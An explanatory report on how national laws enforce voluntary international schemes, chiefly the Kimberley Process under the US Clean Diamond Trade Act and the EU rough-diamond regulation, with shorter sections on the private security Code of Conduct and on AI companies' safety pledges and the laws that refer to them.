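# National laws that enforce voluntary international schemes, from conflict diamonds to AI company pledges

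## Voluntary international schemes and how a national law can enforce them

A hybrid scheme is an international set of rules that governments, companies and civil society groups write and run jointly, without a treaty. The best-known example is the Kimberley Process (KP), which since 2003 has required a government-backed certificate for rough diamonds to cross borders. Another is the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (the Code), which dates from November 2010 and covers firms that supply armed guards and similar services, often in war zones.

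A voluntary international scheme has no legal force of its own, because it is an agreement among officials, traders and campaigners rather than a treaty or a statute. Anyone who breaks it may lose customers or be expelled, but no court can fine them for it. A national legislature can change that by passing a law that refers to the scheme. The EU did so for diamonds in 2002 and the United States in 2003, and Switzerland did so for security companies in 2013. The EU and the United States also have laws on minerals from conflict areas that rely on voluntary guidance. More recently, the EU, California and New York have passed laws that give some legal force to the safety pledges of AI companies.

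### The Kimberley Process

During the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo paid for their wars partly with diamonds, which buyers could not tell from any others. *Critical Issues Remain in Deterring Conflict Diamond Trade* (2002), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), states that diamonds become virtually untraceable once mixed and polished, and that no international system certified a stone's origin. US import controls could not detect conflict diamonds because they did not require a certificate of the country of extraction.

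Negotiations on a remedy began in 2000, according to *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (Smillie, 2005), a history by a civil society participant. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/55/56* (2000), adopted on 1 December of that year, called for detailed proposals for a certification scheme. The resolution gave civil society a smaller role than the diamond industry. Governments were to negotiate in close collaboration with the industry and take the views of civil society into account.

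Ministers and delegation heads from 35 states and the European Community adopted the finished document at Interlaken, Switzerland, on 5 November 2002. In their declaration, reproduced in full in IDEX Online's *Interlaken Declaration On The Kimberley Process* (2002), they set the launch for 1 January 2003 and agreed that implementation would rest on "our respective laws and internal systems of control". The European Community attached a statement calling its undertaking a "political commitment". The UN Security Council (2003) strongly supported the scheme that January. However, GAO auditors had already judged in June 2002 that the proposal lacked the elements needed for reasonable assurance that it would work. Smillie recalls that the first six months were very uneven, but the system was running by the middle of 2003.

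The drafters wrote the scheme as recommendations and claimed no legal authority for it. Its text is annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), the EU law on rough diamonds. The preamble ends with the Participants, the states and regional organisations that apply the scheme, agreeing to "RECOMMEND THE FOLLOWING PROVISIONS". The sections that follow use "should" where a treaty would normally use "shall". Under these provisions, each Participant should require a certificate with every shipment and should ensure that no rough diamonds come from or go to a non-Participant.

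Under one of these recommendations, Section IV(d), each Participant should "amend or enact appropriate laws or regulations" to implement and enforce the scheme, and should maintain dissuasive and proportional penalties. So the negotiators built a voluntary scheme that could work only if each government made it compulsory at home. They also gave governments a commercial reason to do so, since a country outside the scheme would lose its trade in rough diamonds with every country in it.

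The scheme is only partly joint, because only states and regional organisations can be Participants, while industry and civil society representatives attend the plenary meetings as observers. The industry contributes a voluntary system of warranties, under which traders guarantee the origin of their stones, independent auditors check individual companies, and the trade sets internal penalties.

### The Montreux Document and the Code

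In private security, governments acted first and companies followed. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together officials from 17 states, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, for a series of meetings beginning in 2006. The meetings produced the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), dated 17 September 2008. It restates the existing duties of states that hire security companies, host them or have them registered on their territory, and lists good practices for those states, such as an authorisation system. The governments consulted industry and civil society, but companies and campaign groups cannot join. The preface describes the document as "not a legally binding instrument".

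That left companies with nothing to sign until the Code was launched. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) page *Private security services* (2026) gives the launch date as 9 November 2010. Companies that adopt the Code promise, among other things, to allow the use of firearms against people only in self-defence, in defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that threatens life. The Code binds companies only as members. Paragraph 14 of the current text, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), provides that it "creates no legal obligations and no legal liabilities" beyond those that already exist. The ICRC's *Montreux Document in a nutshell* therefore overstates the Code's legal force when it describes it as one that "binds member companies".

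The Code's founders also committed to creating an independent oversight body within 18 months. It was set up in 2013 as the Code Association (ICoCA), a non-profit association under Swiss law based in Geneva. ICoCA's constitution, *The Articles of Association*, gives civil society much more power than it has in the Kimberley Process. The board has twelve directors, four each from companies, governments and civil society. An ordinary decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group, so three directors from any one group can block it. ICoCA lists the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the United States and Canada as the current holders of the four government seats.

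The Association certifies companies for three years at a time, monitors their work in the field and receives complaints. If a company ignores a request for corrective action, the board can at most suspend it or end its membership. It cannot fine the company or order it to pay compensation. Membership gets its value mostly from customers. ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the secretariat told the board that tender requirements largely drive the Association's growth, with clients in markets such as Iraq and Somalia increasingly demanding certification. Government membership has also grown, from three in 2017 to ten, still a small share of the world's states.

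### The AI companies' pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first widely noticed set of AI safety pledges at the White House on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised, for instance, to have people inside and outside the firm probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and to publish reports on what significant new models can and cannot do. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released.

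The companies intended these promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Apple later brought the total to sixteen. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers US government technology, asked the signatories whether they would keep to the commitments under the Trump administration. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

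The text names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, raises one qualification. The US Federal Trade Commission has a general power to police deceptive business practices, which might cover a company that publicly promises one thing and does another. The commission would then be enforcing honesty towards the public, with no say over how demanding the promise was.

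The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the text, which describes these too as "voluntary commitments". The main one was to publish a safety framework explaining how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models, before the next summit in France in February 2025. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement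 and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before the French summit, which brought the number of companies to twenty. Twelve of them had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Eight of these frameworks included conditions for halting development of a model. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. By then the deadline was ten months past, and the commitments gave no official the power to act against companies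 that had missed it.

The AI pledges are therefore only partly hybrid schemes. Governments brokered both sets and companies signed them, but civil society has no vote in either. Neither set has a certificate like the Kimberley Process's or an oversight body like the Code Association.

### Five ways to attach legal force

Legislators have used at least five techniques to make such promises enforceable. The bluntest is to bar uncertified goods from the market. Article 3 of the EU diamond regulation, which the Council of the European Union adopted six weeks after the Interlaken meeting, prohibits importing rough diamonds unless they arrive in a sealed container with a certificate from a Participant. The ban applies to every importer, including those who never endorsed the scheme, and officials can enforce it by inspecting parcels. The technique relies on physical goods, so it is much harder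 to apply to the conduct of a guard in Baghdad or to a model that customers reach over the internet.

Where there are no goods to stop at the border, a law can require companies to join a named scheme. Switzerland did this with the Code, in an act that has governed security services provided abroad by Swiss-based companies since 2015. Such a requirement strengthens the scheme's own discipline. Expulsion from the Code Association is ordinarily a commercial setback, but where membership is compulsory it also puts the company in breach of the law. However, the law then depends on a private body, and the requirement means little if that body admits everyone and expels no one.

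Recognition gives members of a private scheme some legal benefit once officials decide the scheme is good enough, but companies remain free not to join. The EU diamond regulation does this alongside its import ban. A trade organisation can apply to the European Commission for listing if it requires independent audits of its members and expels those who seriously break the rules. An exporter who belongs to a listed organisation may then be able to prove lawful import with a signed declaration, while other exporters must provide other conclusive evidence. The Commission can delist an organisation that breaks its undertakings.

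The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, who can show compliance by signing and adhering to a voluntary code of practice. Developers that don't sign still have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance another way.

California's legislature went further in deferring to the companies. Its Senate Bill 53 requires a large AI developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework for catastrophic risks, as quoted by METR. The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the company chooses its commitments, so a company that promises little has few obligations. This approach spares lawmakers from settling technical thresholds on which experts disagree, and it can make a framework that a company has already published enforceable.

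### Fixed and updating references

A law that relies on an outside text has to specify which version of the text applies. A fixed reference adopts the text as it stood on a stated date. The EU diamond regulation, for example, defines the certification scheme "as set out in Annex I", so if the Participants revise the scheme, EU law stays the same until the EU changes the annex. An updating reference adopts the text and any later changes to it. Canada's *Export and Import of Rough Diamonds Act*, for example, defines the Kimberley Process as an international understanding "as that understanding is amended from time to time".

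A fixed reference can become outdated. The members of the Code Association amended the Code in December 2021, so a law tied to the 2010 text would now enforce a superseded version. An updating reference avoids this problem but gives outsiders a share of lawmaking. Amendments to the Code need a two-thirds vote in each of the Association's three groups, so security companies, campaign groups and foreign governments could change a country's law without a vote in its parliament. Drafters can also combine the two approaches. The EU fixed the text of the Kimberley scheme but let the Commission update the list of Participants, which has to change as countries join and leave.

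The choice is most awkward when the company that the law is meant to restrain also writes the outside text. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A law fixed to the first version would hold the company to a document it has since replaced. If the law instead follows the current version, the company can change its legal duties by publishing a new one.

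## The US Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003

President George W. Bush signed the Clean Diamond Trade Act on 25 April 2003, nearly four months after the Kimberley Process began operating. Until then the United States had followed the UN Security Council in restricting rough diamonds country by country, barring all stones from Liberia and admitting those from Sierra Leone only with a certificate of origin. The act extended the certificate requirement to rough diamonds from all countries. In the opening findings of the U.S. Congress' *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), legislators cited the wars in Sierra Leone, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They also worried that a consumer backlash against diamonds would damage countries such as Botswana and Namibia, where the trade was legitimate.

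### What the act bans

Section 4 requires the president to ban imports and exports of rough diamonds except those "controlled through the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme". Under section 3's definition of that phrase, the country at the other end of the trade must be a Participant. The shipment must also comply with the scheme as the president's regulations set it out, or come under a different system that the president judges to meet substantially the same standards.

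Whether an import is legal under the act depends on how traders handled the shipment, not on what the diamond's sale funded. Importing a stone without a certificate is illegal even if it came from a peaceful mine, while importing a properly certified stone is legal even if soldiers abused the miners who dug it up. Governments and campaigners still dispute which violence the scheme should cover. Relying on certificates makes the ban much easier to enforce, since a customs officer can check a certificate but cannot reconstruct a diamond's past. However, it also means that the reliability of the certificates limits how effective the act can be.

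The ban applies to anyone who imports or exports rough diamonds. Bush put it into effect on 30 July 2003 through Executive Order 13312, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Clean Diamond Trade* chapter. The order also prohibits conspiracies to break the ban and bars US persons anywhere in the world from transactions that evade it. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, and American companies, including their foreign branches, so a New York dealer cannot escape the law by arranging an illegal import from an office in Antwerp.

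The act covers only diamonds that are unworked or simply sawn, cleaved or roughly shaped. It excludes polished stones and jewellery, so a smuggler could try to launder a stone by having it cut abroad. Congress anticipated this, and section 12 requires the president to report each year on any evidence that people are cutting diamonds to get round the scheme.

The president can also exempt a country from the ban for up to a year at a time. He must find either that the country is taking effective steps to implement the scheme or that the exemption serves the US national interest, and must report the finding to four congressional committees. The national-interest ground is broad, but to keep an exemption in place, the president must justify it again at least once a year.

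### A fixed text and a changing list of countries

The act uses a fixed text to define the Kimberley scheme: the standards, practices and procedures in the document cited in the Interlaken Declaration of 5 November 2002. However, Congress expected the scheme to change. In section 10 it called the Kimberley Process "an ongoing process" and urged the president to work with other Participants to strengthen it.

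Bush insisted, for constitutional reasons, on reading the act as referring to a fixed version of the scheme. In his *Statement on Signing the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), he accepted that he could choose to issue regulations matching later changes to the scheme, but said the Constitution did not allow anyone to require a president to follow those changes without new legislation. His executive order then excluded any change to the scheme after 25 April 2003, the day he signed the act.

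Under the Act, a Participant is any state, customs territory or regional organisation that the secretary of state identifies as one. The government publishes the list of Participants in the Federal Register, its official journal, and updates it as needed. For example, when the Kimberley Process expelled the Republic of Congo in July 2004, the secretary of state had to remove the country from the US list before the expulsion could affect what American importers were allowed to buy.

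The secretary has similar discretion over other countries' control systems. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rough Diamonds Control Regulations*, which the Treasury first issued in August 2003, let the secretary modify the usual requirements after determining that a Participant's alternative system substantially meets the Kimberley standards.

### Penalties

Section 8 originally set a maximum civil penalty of $10,000 for violating any licence, order or regulation under the act. Wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $50,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. Company officers who wilfully take part face the same punishment. Ordinary customs laws also apply, so the government can seize and keep the diamonds.

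The civil maximum is now $17,062 per violation. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, adjusts it for inflation and last raised it in January 2025, from $16,630 (OFAC, 2025). The maximum did not rise in 2026. A government shutdown had stopped the publication of price data for October 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, and without that month's figure agencies had no statutory basis for an adjustment. The criminal fine can exceed $50,000, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) allows for an increase under the general federal statute on fines.

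Most traders would lose more by forfeiting their diamonds than by paying the civil penalty. Figures for 2005 from the US government's audit office imply rough-diamond exports of about $511 million under 1,970 certificates, an average of roughly $260,000 a shipment. A fine of $17,062 would be under 7% of that. Forfeiture takes the whole parcel, but only if someone notices that it is illegal.

### The private body behind US certificates

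The act makes Customs and Border Protection responsible for checking imports and the Census Bureau for exports, but neither agency issues the certificates that exported diamonds need. A government office issues them in most Participants. The United States left this to the US Kimberley Process Authority, a private non-profit founded in 2003. Representatives of the diamond industry choose its three unpaid directors, who may not buy or sell diamonds, and fees from licensees fund it.

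The Authority produces the certificates but does not issue them directly. GAO's main study of the act, *Conflict Diamonds* (2006), found that the Authority relied on 17 licensed private firms to issue them. Some were freight companies and others were diamond traders. Each firm had to store blank certificates securely, keep records of every shipment for five years, report monthly to the Authority and submit to its audits.

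These firms did not have to open parcels, so the government-backed certificates they issued rested largely on the exporter's own word. An exporter signed a statement that the diamonds had been handled in line with the Kimberley Process, and the licensee accepted it. Two freight companies that issued about half of the US certificates in 2005 told the auditors that they did not examine what they shipped. They considered the exporters responsible for keeping proof of legal import. A co-director of the Authority said that the licensee and the exporter were responsible for the information, and a senior State Department official also said that the licensees were responsible.

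Congress had tried to guard against this in section 5(c), which requires a government agency to review any US issuer of certificates every year and report the results to Congress. The State Department sent reports covering 2003, 2004 and 2005. GAO judged them more descriptive than evaluative and found that the department had no formal plan for its oversight. The Authority's supervision was equally weak. It had visited 5 of its 17 licensees and had no plan for further visits or procedure for deciding whom to visit.

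Foreign customs officials caught some of the resulting mistakes. In 2005 one country received 26 US certificates altered with correction fluid, 10 with typographical errors and 5 with wrong dates. A second country reported similar problems. These errors do not prove smuggling, but a certificate meant to resist forgery loses much of its value if officials get used to seeing altered ones.

### What the auditors found in 2006

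Section 13 of the act required an independent audit. GAO staff worked on it from September 2005 to September 2006, examining how the United States applied the act at home and supported the scheme abroad. They interviewed officials, traders and campaigners, visited countries including Belgium, Canada, Sierra Leone and Liberia, and analysed the Census Bureau's trade data. They also obtained records from four of America's main trading partners, which allowed them to compare US practice with that of other countries.

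The United States reported exporting about 3 million more carats of rough diamonds than it imported in 2003. This was an obvious anomaly because the country has almost no diamond mines and polishes some of the rough stones it imports, so over time it should export fewer carats than it buys. The Kimberley Process had expelled the Republic of Congo for a comparable discrepancy, after the country exported far more than it could have mined or imported.

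Much of the American gap came from bad statistics. Filers had recorded polished stones and jewellery as rough diamonds. When a shipment's price looked implausible, the Census Bureau also replaced the declared weight with an estimate based on past prices. This gave a wrong weight whenever the error was in the declared value. The bureau stopped replacing weights, began taking its figures from Kimberley certificates and changed its computer systems to reject any rough-diamond entry without a certificate number. By 2005 the gap had fallen below 300,000 carats. The rest might have come from dealers selling old stock, but no agency had established this, so GAO could not rule out that some of it came from illegal stones.

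Customs specialists checked the documents for every import but opened parcels much less often. Random checks selected fewer than 1% of rough-diamond shipments a year, and other inspections depended on intelligence or the judgement of officers at each port. In two exercises, one in 2004 and one in 2005, officers inspected every rough-diamond import at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport, which received about 85% of the country's rough-diamond imports. They found high compliance, which is the best evidence in the audit that the import controls were working, but the customs agency had no plan to hold another exercise. No government agency physically inspected exports.

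The United States did worst at confirming that diamonds had arrived. Participants are supposed to tell the exporting country when a shipment reaches its destination, so that nobody can divert it on the way. The Treasury required the final recipient of each shipment to do this within 15 days, but no agency checked whether recipients did. They confirmed 36 of 1,466 shipments from Belgium in 2004, about 2%, while all other countries together confirmed 95% of theirs. They confirmed 3 of 235 shipments from Israel. The rule already carried civil and criminal penalties, so the problem was poor enforcement rather than how the rule was written.

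Modest enforcement increased compliance. Between April and June 2006, the State Department wrote to about 150 importers to remind them of the rule. By June, Belgium was receiving confirmations for 35% of its shipments to the United States, up from 18% in 2005. In August, the Treasury opened investigations and began issuing subpoenas to importers who had still not complied.

Customs officers had made seven seizures under the act by the time of the audit. In one case, the shipment had neither a valid certificate nor a sealed, tamper-resistant container. Three other cases had closed, one of them with a fine, and three remained open. So small a number is consistent with the high compliance at JFK, but also with officers rarely opening parcels.

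GAO made seven recommendations, six of them about American controls. They included regular inspections of imports and exports, a government system for tracking confirmations, and proper plans for reviewing the Authority and its licensees. The departments of State, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Interior agreed with the recommendations.

The government has since tightened some of the reporting rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), importers and exporters have had to send reports to the State Department since May 2008 that include any diamonds still unsold at the end of the period, or face penalties. These reports show officials how much dealers hold in stock, which could help explain an excess of exports. The Treasury also uses the information for enforcement and civil penalties, according to an official notice reprinted in Visual Compliance's *Proposed Collection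 Comment Request for Rough Diamonds Reporting Requirements* (2011). GAO had found that a confidentiality law stopped the Census Bureau from discussing individual shipments with other countries. To address this, the bureau later amended its rules to make clear that it collects certificate data under the diamond act and not under that law, according to International Trade Compliance Update, a trade-law publication.

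Regular inspection should also be much easier today, because the trade is smaller. The United States recorded 470 import certificates and 486 export certificates in 2024 (Kimberley Process, 2025), with exports at about a quarter of the 2005 figure. Customs officers could inspect every imported and exported parcel by opening about four each working day.

### Why the ban needed permission from the WTO

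The Kimberley Process works by excluding outsiders, which creates a problem under trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) expects its members to treat each other equally, so a government cannot refuse goods from one country that it accepts from another, as the jewellery trade magazine JCK explained when the waiver was first under discussion. If the United States accepts rough diamonds from a Participant but refuses identical ones from a WTO member outside the scheme, the excluded country has grounds for complaint.

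The United States and other Participants therefore asked for a waiver, which WTO members granted on 15 May 2003. Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Waiver Certification* (2003) identifies the three provisions of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade that the waiver set aside. Article I:1 requires members to extend any trade advantage to all other members, Article XI:1 forbids most import and export bans, and Article XIII:1 requires any permitted restriction to apply equally to every member. The waiver covers only measures necessary to stop trade with non-Participants, and only for governments that asked for it or later notified the WTO that they wanted to be included.

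The scheme may not have needed a waiver, because the same agreement already contains exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals or human life, and for action that the UN Charter requires to maintain peace. A government could have relied on these if its diamond ban were challenged, but it would have had to wait for a complaint and then persuade a WTO panel that an exception applied. A waiver settles the matter in advance. However, asking for one can look like an admission that banning goods that finance atrocities would otherwise break the rules, which may make it harder for a government to defend a similar ban without a waiver.

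Feichtner (2014), in *The Waiver Power of the WTO*, makes a more positive case for waivers, using the Kimberley decision as one of two examples. She argues that when WTO rules clash with another body of international rules, the underlying conflict is often between interests, and governments should resolve it through politics. The waiver procedure could give them a forum where non-economic interests also count. But a political solution has to be renewed, and the American law shows how awkward that can become.

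### A law that depends on a waiver

The waiver was still pending while Congress worked on the bill. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 108-36* (2003), the WTO's goods council had recommended approval, but the final decision was not due until mid-May. Congress responded with an unusual clause, section 15, under which the act takes effect only when the president certifies to Congress that an applicable WTO waiver, or an applicable Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, is in force. The act then remains in effect only "during those periods in which, as certified by the President to the Congress," one of them applies. Chapter VII allows the Security Council to issue binding orders. The Security Council's expression of support for the Kimberley Process in January 2003 was not a binding order, so the act has depended on the waiver.

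WTO members have extended the waiver four times, sometimes shortly before it expired. In 2006 they extended it with 12 days left, after GAO had warned that the act might lapse if the waiver did. The 2018 extension ran to the end of 2024, according to a WTO list (2020). Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) records that the next request was on the agenda for the General Council meeting of 16–17 December 2024. The council granted it on the first day. The waiver runs until 31 December 2030, according to the agenda for the council's meeting a year later, which is reproduced in Kanth's *WTO* (2025), a report for the Third World Network.

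| WTO decision | Waiver runs to | Presidential certification in the U.S. Code's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2003 | 31 December 2006 | 29 July 2003 |
| 19 December 2006 | 31 December 2012 | 8 October 2009 |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2018 | None; the notes cite the WTO decision |
| 26 July 2018 | 31 December 2024 | None; the notes cite the WTO decision |
| 16 December 2024 | 31 December 2030 | The notes do not mention this extension |

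The certifications have been much less regular than the waivers. The first, from Bush, covered the period to the end of 2006. The next came from Barack Obama in October 2009, nearly three years after the WTO had extended the waiver. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Certification That a Waiver Within the Meaning of the Clean Diamond Trade* (2009), Obama covered the gap by certifying that a waiver had been in effect continuously since January 2003. For the 2012 and 2018 extensions, the U.S. Code notes give only WTO document numbers. The notes may be incomplete, but they don't show whether any president has certified the waivers for the years since 2012, including the current one.

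Bush had claimed wide discretion over certification when he signed the act. He argued that a strict duty to certify might unconstitutionally give legislative power to international bodies, because a vote in Geneva or New York would then determine whether an American statute was in force. He would therefore treat certification as his own decision and would not consider himself obliged to withdraw it because of any particular event. This reading would help a president who wanted to keep the act in force after a waiver had ended, but it would help less if a certification had passed its stated end date and nobody had issued another.

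US agencies have continued to treat the act as binding. The Treasury, for example, raised the civil penalty two weeks after the 2018 extension expired. But if no certification covers the present period, a trader facing a penalty could argue from the wording of section 15 that the act was not in effect when the diamonds arrived. The president could respond with a retroactive certification covering the gap, as Obama did. That might be enough to uphold a civil penalty or a seizure, but prosecution on that basis would be riskier because the Constitution forbids punishing people for conduct that was legal at the time.

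## The EU regulation on rough diamonds

The EU's diamond law remains in force until the EU repeals it, unlike the American act, which depends on a WTO waiver. National governments, meeting as the Council of the European Union, adopted the law, Council Regulation 2368/2002, on 20 December 2002. According to its preamble, they did so because UN sanctions on diamonds from Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia had neither kept conflict diamonds out of the legitimate trade nor ended the wars. The import and export controls took effect on 1 February 2003.

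An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so the import ban could bind traders without any national parliament passing a law. The EU is a single Participant in the Kimberley Process (KP), represented by the European Commission, and its 27 members count as one territory. A dealer therefore needs a KP certificate to bring rough diamonds into the EU or send them out, but not to move them from Antwerp to Lisbon. Northern Ireland still follows the EU rules after Brexit. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on Trading with the European Union (EU)* (2021), a parcel going from London to Belfast needs a certificate even though it never leaves the United Kingdom.

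The Council copied the entire Kimberley document into the regulation as Annex I, and nobody has amended it since. The rules that bind traders are mostly in the regulation's own articles, which turn the Kimberley recommendations into duties. Newer Kimberley decisions can reach EU traders through the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. In 2011, for example, the Participants agreed on ways for importing countries to confirm that a shipment had arrived, and the Commission included these in its guidelines.

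### A parcel from Botswana to Dubai

Suppose a dealer in Antwerp buys €1 million of rough diamonds from Botswana and later sells them to a customer in Dubai. Botswana and the United Arab Emirates are both Participants, so the regulation allows the trade. For the import, Article 3 requires a certificate, validated by Botswana's authority, that clearly identifies the consignment. The diamonds must also arrive in a tamper-resistant container with Botswana's seals unbroken.

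The parcel will probably land at Zaventem, the main Brussels airport. AWDC, the private foundation that runs Antwerp's Diamond Office, describes the usual route from there in its guide *Import & Export Procedures Diamant in België* (2026). A specialised carrier declares the sealed goods to customs and takes them to the Diamond Office, where they are kept in a safe under customs supervision until the dealer collects them. Article 4 allows officials to postpone the Kimberley check until the parcel reaches the Diamond Office.

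Only seven authorities in the EU may carry out that check. They are in Antwerp, Bucharest, Dublin, Idar-Oberstein, Lisbon, Prague and Turin. A dealer in a country without one can still import rough diamonds, but must send them to one of the seven for checking before customs can release them.

Article 4 lets each authority either open every container or use risk analysis to decide which to open. Belgium checks the contents of every shipment from outside the EU. Officials from the economy ministry, FPS Economy, supervise an expert who opens the sealed parcel and compares the stones with the invoice. These experts must pass a proficiency test before the minister accredits them, according to the ministry's guide for traders, *Registration as a dealer in diamonds and/or synthetic diamonds*.

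This is much stricter than American practice at the time of GAO's 2006 audit. It is feasible partly because all of Belgium's checks take place in one building. Ministry experts in Antwerp already opened every packet of diamonds before the EU adopted the regulation, according to a speaker at a Belgian Senate hearing. In ordinary customs work, he said, the volume of containers had made risk analysis unavoidable. The dealer pays for the inspection. The Diamond Office charges 0.04% on shipments of up to €5 million, or €400 for this parcel.

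If everything matches, Article 5 requires the authority to confirm this on the original certificate within ten working days and give the dealer an authenticated copy. Belgium should also tell Botswana that the parcel has arrived, by returning a coupon, sending an email or sending a monthly list. In the United States, private recipients were responsible for sending this notice and mostly neglected to do so.

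If the parcel fails the check, the authority must detain it. Officials can release it once someone corrects the problem, but only if the failure was unintentional or another authority caused it. Otherwise the dealer cannot even send the diamonds back to Botswana, a restriction that the Commission's guidelines describe as a strong deterrent. EU customs law also allows officials to confiscate and sell goods that they cannot release.

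The Botswanan certificate covers only the journey to Antwerp. To send the diamonds on to Dubai, the dealer needs a new EU certificate under Articles 11 and 12, and must provide "conclusive evidence" that the diamonds entered the EU lawfully. The authority must also establish that they are really going to a Participant. An expert then checks the contents again and seals the container, and a ministry official validates the certificate, which lasts two months.

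If a dealer has mixed diamonds from Botswana with stones from elsewhere, the EU certificate need not mention Botswana, because the Kimberley document requires a country of origin only for unmixed parcels. The certificate confirms that the diamonds passed through the controlled trade, but it does not prove where they were mined.

### The industry's warranties

A dealer who exports the same parcel he imported can easily prove that the import was lawful, because he has the authenticated copy of the certificate. Proof is harder after dealers in Antwerp have sorted, divided and resold the stones several times. The final exporter may never have dealt with the importer, and would have to produce a chain of invoices leading back to the original certificate.

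The regulation eases this burden by attaching a legal benefit to the industry's voluntary warranties, each seller's written promise that the diamonds are not conflict diamonds. Under Article 13, if the exporter belongs to a trade association listed in Annex V, the authority "may accept" the exporter's signed declaration as conclusive evidence of lawful import. The declaration must give the same details as a sales invoice, including the buyer, the seller, the weight and value of the goods and the delivery date.

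For members of the listed associations, this removes most of the routine paperwork. AWDC tells them that they need to show the underlying evidence only if officials ask. In its guidelines, the Commission calls the arrangement a "fast track" and insists that it is a privilege for the associations and does not transfer government responsibilities to them. This is broadly accurate, since in Antwerp an expert still examines the diamonds and an official still validates the certificate. However, the government accepts the exporter's word on the diamonds' history, which usually can't be determined by inspecting the stones.

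To earn the privilege, an association must show the Commission that it has adopted the rules in Article 17. Each member who deals in rough diamonds has to promise to:

- sell only diamonds from legitimate sources that comply with the Kimberley Process and the relevant UN resolutions, and put a signed guarantee to that effect on every invoice;
- refuse diamonds from suspect or unknown sources, from non-Participants, from regions under an official warning about conflict diamonds, and from suppliers found guilty of breaking conflict-diamond laws;
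- make sure that employees who trade rough diamonds know the rules;
- keep all invoices, both received and issued, for at least three years; and
- hire an independent auditor to certify that the records are accurate and that any improper transactions the auditor identified have gone to the authorities.

The association itself must investigate suspected violations fairly, expel any member who has seriously broken these promises, publicise the expulsion and notify the Commission. It must also give officials a complete list of its members who deal in rough diamonds and report any changes.

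A dealer who does not join a listed association and gives no warranties can still export diamonds by documenting each shipment. An expelled dealer can therefore keep exporting, although the process is slower and the dealer's reputation may suffer. A false declaration is more serious, because the exporter has used false evidence to get a government certificate and could face national penalties as well as expulsion.

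The main weakness is that a seller may base the guarantee on the supplier's written warranty. If the first seller in a chain lies, later sellers can repeat the false claim in good faith. An auditor can check that the invoices exist and match, but would struggle to detect smuggled stones that entered the chain with a plausible invoice.

### Who supervises the associations

Article 17 lets the authorities test whether the system works. They can demand any information they need from an association or its members. Where circumstances justify it, they can also require "additional guarantees" that the association can run a credible system. They must investigate credible reports of violations and send the Commission an assessment every year. The Commission can also order the national authority to carry out an inquiry.

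If an inquiry finds that an association is breaking the rules, the national authority must notify the Commission, which then takes steps to remove the association from Annex V. A committee of member states assists with the decision. Delisting would take the fast track away from every member, including the honest ones, so it is best suited to an association that has stopped disciplining its members. If a single dealer is dishonest, officials can simply ask that dealer for full documents, because Article 13 allows them to accept a declaration but doesn't require it.

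The Commission listed four associations in 2003, all of them Antwerp diamond exchanges: the Antwerpsche Diamantkring, the Beurs voor Diamanthandel, the Diamantclub van Antwerpen and the Vrije Diamanthandel. In September 2004 their presidents signed a protocol with Belgium's economy minister on how the system would operate. The June 2025 text lists only these same four exchanges, and the Commission does not appear to have delisted any association for misconduct. This could reflect good discipline in the exchanges or lenient supervision. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the regulation does not require anyone to publish the annual assessments.

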